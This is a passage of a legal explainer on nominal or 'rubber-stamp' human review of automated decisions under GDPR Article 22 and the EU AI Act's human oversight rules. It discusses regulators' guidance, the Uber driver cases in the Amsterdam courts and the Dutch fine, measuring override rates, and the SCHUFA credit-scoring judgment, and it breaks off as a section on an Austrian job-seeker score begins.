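# Rubber-stamp human review under GDPR Article 22 and the EU AI Act's human oversight rules

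## The two laws and the terms they use

Two European Union laws set out the role a person must play when software helps to make decisions about people. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the EU's main law on personal data, and its Article 22 restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". The AI Act of 2024 covers artificial intelligence systems, and its Article 14 requires the companies that provide certain systems to build them so that people can oversee them. Neither rule does much good if the person approves whatever the machine produces, which critics call rubber-stamping.

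Suppose a customer applies for a loan, and the bank's software scores the application and recommends a refusal. An employee reads the recommendation and clicks "confirm", and the bank refuses the loan. If the employee confirms every recommendation without looking at the application, the software determines the outcome, even though the employee formally makes the decision.

European lawmakers worried about automated decisions well before banks had anything like today's software. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a study of the rule that preceded Article 22, traces their reasons through the drafting papers of the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation. In 1990 the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It feared that powerful institutions would judge a person by a "data shadow", the image formed by that person's records.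 In 1992 it added a concern that human decision-makers might give a computer's result too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary on the present rule, adds human dignity as a reason for it, since nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

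### The three conditions of Article 22(1)

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, the controller is whoever determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. The data subject is the identifiable person the data is about. In the loan case, the bank is the controller and the customer is the data subject. The employee is neither, and acts for the bank.

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only when three conditions hold: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it produces legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as economic situation, reliability or performance at work. The article has three exceptions, each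 of which requires safeguards for the person.

Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives the examples of "automatic refusal of an online credit application" and online recruiting without any human intervention. ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* notes that recitals are not binding in themselves, but that lawyers use them to interpret the articles. They matter more than usual here because the GDPR's list of definitions includes neither "decision" nor "solely".

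Bygrave's readings of the same words in the older rule remain a useful starting point. He argued that deciding about someone means adopting a stance towards them that has some binding force on the decision-maker, who is therefore likely to act on it. Calling the result "advice" or a "plan" does not by itself take it outside the rule. Legal effects are those that alter or determine a person's rights or duties. Significant effects are harder to define. Bygrave thought that they need not be financial, and that a decision can be significant even if it changes nothing, as when a psychometric test leads an employer to hire none of the applicants. The Commission did not think that sending a brochure to a list of people chosen by computer affected them significantly.

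A refused loan therefore meets two of the conditions with little dispute. It is a decision, and Recital 71 lists automatic credit refusal as an example of one with serious effects. The disputed condition is whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

If "solely" were read strictly, the rule would cover nothing, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly automated. Bygrave instead proposed a relative reading, under which a decision rests solely on automated processing when no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome. That includes a decision that formally belongs to a person but comes from a computer, if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes final. On this reading, the rule still covers the refusal even though a bank employee confirmed it, because that employee confirms everything. This was one scholar's interpretation,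 made when there was little official guidance, but European regulators have since taken a similar view.

If an employee really does weigh the application, Article 22 does not apply to the decision. Lawyers call human involvement meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence and information to change the result and actually considers it. Nominal review, also called token or rubber-stamp review, is sign-off with no real influence on the result. A bank that wants to avoid the restrictions has obvious reasons to place a person at the end of the process and to keep that person's work quick and cheap. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement in practice and so appears to escape the prohibition.

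### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The word "solely" goes back to a French statute on computing and civil liberties. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the text that the French parliament adopted in December 1977, which became law the following month. For decisions that involved an appraisal of human behaviour, Article 2 barred courts from relying on an automated profile of the person concerned as a basis. Officials and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not the "seul fondement", or only basis, for their decision. Article 3 added a right to know and contest the data and the reasoning used.

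According to Bygrave, only the first Spanish and Portuguese data protection laws followed with comparable provisions before the EU took up the idea in Directive 95/46/EC of 1995. A directive requires each member state to pass its own legislation, and Article 15 of this one required them to grant everyone a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives Article 15's nickname as the "Kafka provision".

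The Commission's 1992 draft of the rule covered only decisions "adversely affecting" a person. In its commentary, the Commission accepted that a lender could approve loans on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, the lender had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by postponing the answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The final text omitted "adversely", although Bygrave doubted that purely beneficial decisions would ever fall under the rule.

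Article 15 achieved little. It also required that the processing be intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or conduct. The Commission considered that this excluded a cash machine that refused money because the customer had exceeded a credit limit, since the machine drew up no profile of anyone's personality. National laws also differed. Belgium enacted a prohibition, while Norway, which is outside the EU but passed similar legislation, gave people a right that they had to exercise themselves. Bygrave compared the whole provision to a house of cards because it collapsed if one condition failed. The overview of the GDPR calls Article 15 a "dead letter" and expected little more of Article 22, though later court rulings suggest that this forecast was too gloomy.

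The GDPR kept the idea, including the word "solely", but made some changes. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Article 22(1) no longer makes the evaluation of personal aspects a separate condition and mentions profiling only as something that automated processing includes, though Recital 71 still refers to decisions "evaluating personal aspects". Article 22(1) also adds the word "similarly", which means that other effects must be comparable in significance to legal ones.

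### Risk categories and roles in the AI Act

The AI Act's rules depend on the system and its intended use, whereas Article 22 applies to decisions about people. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Commission's 2021 proposal, which distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk and sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Transparency duties apply to certain other systems, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

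The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is through product safety law, which covers, for example, AI used as a safety component in a product that must undergo third-party assessment. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named in the annex count, such as recruitment and assessing a natural person's creditworthiness. The credit entry does not cover software that scores only companies.

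Annex III has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so the bank's loan software stays high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, a system's intended purpose is decisive, and human involvement does not change it. The degree of involvement can be evidence that a system performs only a procedural or preparatory task, but a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to take part. The draft may change, but this point follows closely from how Article 6 works.

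According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider under the AI Act develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the loan case, the software company is the provider, and the bank is both the deployer and the controller under the GDPR. A bank that builds a scoring tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

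Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand it, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override or stop the system. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

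This duty does not yet apply to Annex III systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 22 already applies, but the GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of May 2026, shows that governments were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR.

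### AI agents and approval prompts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making purchases. An approval prompt is a request for a person to permit or reject a proposed action before the agent carries it out. For example, an agent asked to book a train to Lyon might pick a departure and fill in the passenger's details, then display the train and the price with "allow" and "refuse" buttons before it pays.

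The traveller makes the same click as the bank employee, but is spending his or her own money, and nobody is judging another person. An agent inside the bank could also assemble a customer's file, draft the refusal and ask an employee to allow it to send the letter. That click would be much more like the one in the loan case.

Before the 2026 amendments, Article 3 of the AI Act defined sixty-eight terms, but not "agent". Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, since it covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's draft guidelines expressly mention agentic systems. The Commission would classify linked actions or components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so that a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the work into steps that look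 harmless.

Data protection lawyers considered the question earlier. In 2000, Bygrave asked whether the automatic response of an "intelligent agent", software that performs specific tasks for a user with some autonomy and capacity to learn, could be a "decision" at all. He thought it could, either because the program's logical steps are close enough to human reasoning for the law to treat them alike, or because the decision belongs to the person responsible for programming it. He foresaw agents so autonomous that it would be hard to link their behaviour to any particular human, but expected that someone could still be held legally responsible for them.

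### Who decided, and who could oversee

A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a human was meaningfully involved in making it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system remains high-risk however many people review its output, and Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it.

The answers under the two laws can also differ in a single case. The loan software might display its reasons clearly, warn about automation bias and offer a prominent override button, and these features would count in the provider's favour under Article 14. If the employee still confirms every refusal without reading it, the customer has a strong argument that the decision was solely automated under Article 22. Another employee might study each application carefully and reach an independent view, using a system with no usable override or stop function. Article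 22 would then not apply to the refusals, but the provider would still have failed to meet Article 14.

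## How authorities and courts tell real review from nominal review

The GDPR does not define "solely", so regulators have issued guidance on how much human review takes a decision outside Article 22. Authorities across Europe still quote the test in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). The Working Party was an advisory body of national data protection authorities. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced it later in 2018, has endorsed the guidelines.

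### The Working Party's test

The Working Party wrote that a decision based solely on automated processing is one with no human involvement in the decision process. It added that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that any oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Without these qualifications, a company could escape the article by having an employee click "confirm".

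Its example of fabrication is someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result". This is close to Bygrave's reading of the older directive and covers the bank employee who confirms every loan refusal without reading it.

For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party did not explain these terms further, but the loan case suggests what they involve. An employee has authority if they can approve an application that the software recommends refusing. Competence requires knowing enough about lending and how the score works to recognise a bad recommendation. An employee who sees only the score and a button lacks the relevant data, even if they are senior.

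Influence is harder to establish, because a careful employee may agree with the software in every file for a month and produce the same results as a careless one. If "actual influence" required a changed result, the careful employee would fail the test merely because the software was right. A better test is whether the result depended on the employee's judgement, so that a good reason to approve the loan would have led to an approval. The guidelines allow this reading but do not state it.

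Two of the Working Party's examples help show when a decision is solely automated. In the first, the decision is not solely automated because software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision. In the second, which concerns online loans, Article 22 applies if an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the answer automatically, without any "prior and meaningful assessment by a human", but not if a person decides whether to lend, even when that person relies on a profile that software produced.

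The human review must come before the decision. If a bank refuses a customer automatically and offers to review complaints afterwards, the refusal is still an automated decision. The GDPR requires that kind of later review as one safeguard when it permits automated decisions.

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a documented analysis of risks, before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The Working Party's guidelines also say that this assessment should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The record is useful because it predates any dispute, but it describes the process the company planned and may reveal little about what employees do in practice.

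The guidelines are regulators' advice and do not bind courts. Judges interpret the GDPR for themselves, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the last word. The guidelines carry weight mainly because the authorities that wrote them also investigate and fine companies. Judges also draw on them, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in a case about Uber's treatment of its drivers.

### What the Spanish, UK and Dutch authorities specify

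*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), is one of the more practical elaborations of the Working Party's test. It considers separately a reviewer's power to decide, training, independence and resources.

To illustrate the power to decide, the AEPD gives the example of a prisoner's parole application whose file includes an algorithm's prediction of whether the prisoner will reoffend. A prison officer who handles the case cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision and only carries that decision out, so the officer's involvement does not make the process less automated. On training, the AEPD considers that a health professional in the relevant specialty must review an automated diagnosis, because nobody else could make an informed challenge to it.

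The AEPD goes further on independence than the Working Party did. An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many results they can dispute, or make life difficult for those who do. Reviewers and their managers may also defer to the machine of their own accord. The AEPD recommends continuous checks on the review process, including the reviewers' diligence, and in some cases more than one supervisor.

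A reviewer can have formal authority and still be unable to use it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, describes advisors who had the authority to override a system's classifications but often could not intervene effectively because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. The AEPD's criteria expressly cover this situation, and the Working Party's word "authority" might also cover it if read broadly.

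Resources include information, software tools and time. The AEPD thinks reviewers should be able to see the individual's data and learn how the organisation collected it, what context the system left out and where it tends to go wrong. The procedure must also let them step in before the decision takes effect. This may be impossible if the effect is almost immediate, as when a system refuses someone entry to a gym or a flight.

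In the AEPD's example about time, a reviewer must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 a minute over an eight-hour day. Even a qualified and conscientious person could not do this, so the workload alone shows that the review is nominal. An investigator could make the same calculation from a company's staffing figures without interviewing any reviewers.

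The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), developed a similar test. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* distinguishes a person who reviews the decision before it takes effect and "has discretion to alter it" from one who simply applies the system's result. The reviewer has to weigh up and interpret the output, and typing in the data at the start does not count.

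The ICO gives two workplace examples. In the first, a system measures each factory worker's productivity and uses that figure to set their pay for every shift, which makes the pay decision solely automated. In the second, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, but the ICO treats the resulting warning as a human decision because the HR manager reviews the records before issuing it. The second example is of limited help because it assumes that the manager really reviewed the records, which is what the two sides would dispute in a real case.

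The ICO put this guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Under the Act, since February 2026, a decision in the UK counts as based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. British courts must therefore apply the regulators' idea of "meaningful" review as statute, while EU courts still have to derive it from "solely". Neither law specifies how much attention is enough. Anyone applying the UK test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can classify particular kinds of case by regulation. The Act also permits more automated decisions than EU law does.

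In March 2025, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on what makes human intervention meaningful. The draft text, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), repeats the Working Party's test and acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined the term. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when the case warrants it. Formal authority would therefore not be enough if reviewers failed to use it in such cases.

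The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes meaningful oversight as active involvement "that improves the quality of the decisions". The EDPS adopted this definition for a paper on human oversight, not as a reading of Article 22. It could lead to a different result from the Working Party's test. A loan officer who studies every file and overrides the software on bad hunches makes the decisions worse, and so fails the EDPS's definition. Under the Working Party's test, however, that officer has plenty of influence on the result, and if the officer is competent and has all the data, the decision would probably fall outside Article 22.

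### Uber's reviewers in the Amsterdam courts

Two Amsterdam courts examined the same system of human review and disagreed about it. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, three of the drivers received messages with no details of what they had supposedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final.

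Uber answered that software only began the process. A program applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and passed its signals to an operational risk team. Uber's internal protocols required the team to analyse other facts and circumstances, as well as the software's signals, before it confirmed or ruled out fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, adds that two members of the team had to agree on any deactivation.

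The first court ruled on 11 March 2021 and accepted Uber's account. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber had told the judges that a specialised team investigated thoroughly, using its own knowledge and experience. On that basis, the court found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim. The arrangement looks sound by the Working Party's criteria, because the employees could decide against deactivation, had relevant experience, and were supposed to look beyond the software's output.

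The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed most of this on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Turner (2023) reports that the court found the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It therefore treated the deactivations of three of the four drivers as solely automated.

The court's reasons were mostly about proof. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records Uber's claim that members of its risk team in Kraków investigated each case manually after a fraud signal. Uber did not show that this work was significant. It gave the court no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and whose accounts it had then kept or closed based on the conversation. A report in the AI Incident Database, written from the drivers' side, adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications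 clear and had given the drivers no chance to be heard. According to BDK Advokati, Uber also did not explain how the human reviewers had influenced the decisions.

The appeal court called the review "symbolic" because Uber had failed to show that the two people in Kraków did more than click through the cases without reading them. The court did not establish that this was all they did. The first court had been satisfied by a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference to these drivers. The stricter approach seems right, since only Uber held the records of what its employees did. It also fits the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies.

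The same court accepted the review as real for the remaining driver. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation. BDK Advokati reports that the court found this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible. The driver had also received a message describing the conduct in question.

This is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone designing a review process, because the employer, software and protocols were the same for all four drivers. An interview can bring out facts the software lacked, such as a road closure that explains a detour, and it leaves evidence that someone dealt with the case individually. But the court did not require much. An employee can conduct an interview after the decision is effectively settled, and nothing in the published summaries suggests that the judges examined what the interviewer did with the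 driver's answers.

The lack of an interview should not be decisive either. A loan officer can study an applicant's bank statements thoroughly without meeting them, and the Working Party did not include a hearing among its conditions for meaningful review. The lack of contact counted against Uber because the company had so little other evidence of meaningful review.

The drivers were asking for information about Uber's and Ola's algorithms, as Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a commentary on the three judgments. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the court held that this right covers only decisions that fall under Article 22. It therefore granted most of the requests but refused the one from the driver whose review was real. Metikoš criticises this reading because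 an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally makes. The Austrian authority had taken a broader view in 2020 and ordered disclosure in a case where the decision was not fully automated.

Uber was slow to comply with the judgment, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Court of Appeal's judgment does not bind courts in other countries, and another company with better records could successfully defend a similar two-person review.

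### The Dutch fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions also involved Uber's drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch authority (AP) fined the company €824,990,000, the second-highest fine under the GDPR after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took to the French authority. The AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

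The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch authority's findings on incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. The software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud or the ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated it if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

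Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of drivers the systems flagged as suspicious: those who appeared to have taken unnecessary detours to increase the fare, or to have accepted trips they did not intend to complete. Both judgements depend on context that a program could easily lack, such as a blocked street or a passenger who asked for a different route.

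The finding in this case rested on a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French authority that worked with the AP on the investigation. The AP therefore had no reviewer whose authority, competence or diligence it could assess. The fine shows that regulators will punish fully automated decisions severely, but a company that employs a hurried reviewer cannot tell from it how much review would have been enough.

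Uber disputes the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding about drivers with low ratings. When The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) appeared, neither side had published the full decision, so outsiders could not compare the evidence.

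The company also called the fine disproportionate and said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected. The size of the fine depends more on the size of the company than on the number of drivers. The AP told Reuters that it calculated the amount as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover. PPC Land puts that fraction at about 1.85%, and the legal maximum is 4%.

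Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. According to the AP, the company has since stopped the violations. If Uber can show on appeal that employees did look at the low-rated accounts before closing them, the case will become a test of nominal review, because the judges will have to decide whether that look was meaningful. The 2023 judgment suggests that a description of internal procedures would not be enough. Uber's point that the fraud suspensions were brief bears on how seriously they affected drivers, not on whether a person was involved.

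The EDPB plans an enforcement action on recruitment for 2027, which may produce clearer cases. Employers often use software to rank or screen applicants and leave the final choice to a recruiter, so investigators are likely to see many disputes about what the recruiter does and will need some way to measure it.

### Why an override rate alone proves little

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of automated results that a reviewer changes. On its own, it cannot establish whether review is real, because it does not show how many of those results were wrong. Suppose the bank's software recommends 300 refusals in three months and the employee who reviews them overturns three, an override rate of 1%. A critic would take this as proof of rubber-stamping, while the bank would reply that its software is accurate.

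| | If 3 of the 300 were wrong | If 30 of the 300 were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overturned | 3 | 3 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals caught | 3 of 3 | 3 of 30 |
| Wrong refusals confirmed | 0 | 27 |

The table assumes that every refusal the employee overturned was wrong. If the batch contained three errors, the employee found them all and looks diligent. If it contained 30, the employee wrongly left 27 people without a loan, and the review looks nominal. The review could be even worse than the table suggests, because an employee could overturn three sound refusals and miss every error, and the rate would still be 1%.

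A higher override rate is no more reliable. If 30 of the 300 refusals are wrong and an employee overturns 30 at random, the override rate would equal the error rate, but on average only three of the overturned refusals would be wrong. The employee would have approved about 27 applicants whom the bank should have refused, and confirmed about 27 wrong refusals.

To learn how many errors the employee caught, the bank has to re-examine the refusals the employee confirmed. A second lending specialist could decide a random sample of 60 of those 297 files afresh, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first employee's decision. If the employee had caught every error, the specialist should find no wrong refusals. If 27 wrong refusals remained among the 297, the sample would contain five or six on average, and the chance of its containing none would be about one in 600. In practice, two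 competent specialists can disagree about a borderline applicant, so the bank would have to settle in advance what counts as a wrong refusal.

Missed errors still do not show why the employee missed them. Someone who never opened the files and someone who studied them without the necessary training could both leave 27 mistakes uncorrected. Both would fail the Working Party's test, the first for lack of influence and the second for lack of competence. But a capable employee can also consider a hard file properly and make an ordinary human mistake. To tell these situations apart, an investigator would need to know how the employee worked.

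Time per file is the easiest thing to check, since most software logs it. Eight seconds is too short to read a loan application, so a log full of eight-second reviews is strong evidence of nominal review. Long times are weaker evidence of real review, because an employee can leave a file open without reading it.

The logs may also show whether the employee opened the payslips and bank statements or only the page with the score. Sometimes the design of the software is enough to show that the review is nominal. If the review screen shows only a score and two buttons, and the employee has no access to the application, he or she cannot consider all the relevant data, however long the review takes.

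Recorded reasons would help show how reviewers influenced the result, which Uber could not do in Amsterdam. A useful note refers to something in the applicant's file, for example that the missed payments stopped when the applicant found a new job, and explains why this did or did not change the outcome. The same sentence pasted into 297 files suggests that the review was nominal. Even a specific note is weaker evidence than it once was, since a language model can write a plausible one from the file in seconds. The note is more convincing if the logs record that the employee opened the documents it mentions.

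Good figures for the whole batch would not necessarily defeat a claim by one applicant. Article 22 protects each person individually, and the Amsterdam court reached different conclusions about drivers who had gone through the same process. A customer whose refusal the employee confirmed in four seconds could therefore argue that the decision was solely automated, even if the employee had studied the other 299 files carefully.

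## The SCHUFA ruling: when an earlier automated score is itself the decision

In the Amsterdam cases, Uber and its drivers disagreed about what employees did after the software had flagged an account. Case C-634/21 was about an earlier step. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a score, a lender refused a loan, and a German court asked whether the score was itself the decision. On 7 December 2023, in its first interpretation of Article 22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that the score can be the decision.

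### OQ's refused loan

SCHUFA sells businesses information about how creditworthy people are, but does not lend money itself. Its score gives the probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that he or she will behave as the group has.

A lender refused the claimant, whom the judgment calls OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. The score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). SCHUFA would not disclose which data it had used or how much each item counted, because it regarded both as trade secrets. It added that its clients,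 not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined in June 2020 to order SCHUFA to do more. She then sued the state in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. National courts can ask the Court of Justice such questions about how to interpret EU law, and then apply the answer themselves.

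The judges worried about a gap in the right to information about the logic of automated decisions. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information. The lender could not give it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

### How the Court applied the three conditions

The Court of Justice read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It reasoned that Article 22(1) covers acts that affect a person as seriously as a legal effect would, and that under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure".

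The Court dealt with "solely" in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden described it as automated, so the Court considered the condition met. This reasoning is thin because the GDPR's definition of profiling does not require the processing to be solely automated. The Court's adviser had argued more convincingly that nothing in the file suggested a person had assessed anyone individually when SCHUFA produced its scores. Both arguments concern how SCHUFA made the score, so the Court never had to decide how much work a lender's employee must do for a review to be meaningful.

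The Court of Justice considered the lender's conduct only under the third condition, the effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court reasoned that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly. When a score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22(1).

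In the Verfassungsblog commentary, Genicot finds it curious that the Court seems to have swapped the first and third conditions. Whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant would fit more naturally under "decision". The swap did not change the result for OQ, but it makes the judgment awkward to use in disputes about human review, which are usually about whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

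The Court then checked its reading against the purpose of Article 22 and adopted the Wiesbaden judges' argument about the gap. Because three parties were involved, it saw a risk that companies could circumvent the article if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision.

The ruling also settled whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or only a right that people must exercise themselves, a point on which Belgian and Norwegian law had differed before the GDPR. The Court held that it is "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. A bank whose reviewers confirm everything without reading it can therefore break the law even if no customer complains, unless one of the article's three exceptions applies.

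One exception covers decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A provision of German law sets conditions for using credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because it does not regulate how the scores are calculated. The Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

### The Advocate General's opinion

An Advocate General proposes a non-binding answer before the judges rule. In *Conclusions de l'avocat général*, Pikamäe (March 2023) proposed much the same answer as the Court later gave, but wrote more about the people involved. He asked whether the lender had designed its procedure so that the score predetermined the outcome. If it had, he thought it would be excessive formalism to treat the lender's act as the decision merely because the lender formally refused the loan.

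In his view, a procedure is still automated if the person taking part in it cannot influence the causal link between the automated processing and the final decision. This comes close to the "actual influence" that the Article 29 Working Party looked for. It is the clearest statement about nominal review in the case, but the Court did not repeat it.

Under Pikamäe's demanding standard, the automated processing had to be the sole justification for how the lender treated the applicant, and the lender's internal rules and practices should generally leave it no discretion in applying the score. The facts from Wiesbaden fell short of that. Employees could in principle still intervene, and lenders relied on the score heavily but not exclusively. They sometimes refused people with good scores, for example for lack of collateral. He nevertheless thought these findings indicated that the lender's act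 was purely formal, subject to what national courts established in each case.

"No room for manoeuvre" is hard to reconcile with "almost all cases", and the Court avoided the problem by leaving out the first phrase. It also dropped the Advocate General's proposed requirement that the lender consistently rely on scores in this way. A claimant who cites the Court's wording may therefore have less to prove about the lender's habits, although the finding about "almost all cases" also concerned habits.

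He gave practical reasons for making the agency answerable. Many lenders may use the same score, so an error at the agency can harm a person repeatedly. Usually only the agency can correct or erase the data behind the score.

### Does the ruling cover review inside one organisation?

The Court held only that a credit agency's automated calculation of a person's ability to pay is a solely automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. It did not say when an employee's sign-off is nominal, and it did not consider a company that both produces and reviews the score.

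In the loan example from earlier sections, the bank runs the scoring software and its own employee confirms the refusal. There are good arguments for applying the Court's reasoning to that bank. OQ's lender was free to approve her application, but the Court still treated the score as a decision. The applicant is in the same position whether the bank buys the score or calculates it. Pikamäe noted that Article 22 does not specify whether one body or several must carry out the steps, and thought it mattered little that a lender had outsourced some of them. If the ruling applied only to outside agencies, a bank could avoid it by moving the scoring in-house.

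However, the Court of Justice linked the gap in protection to circumstances "in which three stakeholders are involved". A bank that runs its own scoring is the controller for both the score and the lending decision, so it cannot send an applicant elsewhere for an explanation. If its employee's review is nominal, the refusal is already solely automated under the Working Party's test, and the applicant gains little from calling the score a decision as well.

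The two approaches give different answers when the employee is careful. Suppose a loan officer reads every file, has the power to approve, and still refuses nearly everyone with a low score because the files support the score. Under the Working Party's test, the officer's involvement is meaningful and Article 22 does not apply. If "draws strongly" governed the case, the score could be a solely automated decision however carefully the officer reviewed the files, so "solely" would mean little more than "mostly".

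The judgment therefore suggests that a person's formal power to decide differently is not enough to take a decision outside Article 22. Real review may still count even if the reviewer usually agrees with the software. The same uncertainty applies when an AI agent's output settles what a person later approves.

### The Austrian job-seeker score

An Austrian court went further two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. The country's public employment service, the AMS, had been developing a system since 2016 to calculate the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. The system used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, care duties and previous career, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances of finding work. The AMS planned to make advisers use it from January 2021.

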